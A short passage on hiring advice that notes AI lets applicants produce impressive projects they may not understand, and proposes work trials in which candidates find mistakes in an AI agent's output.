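Barnes's respondents strongly advised applicants to publish what they make, so that employers can see they can do the work. AI complicates this advice, because an applicant can now produce an impressive project without understanding much of it. An employer could learn more from a short work trial in which candidates have to find the mistakes in an AI agent's work.
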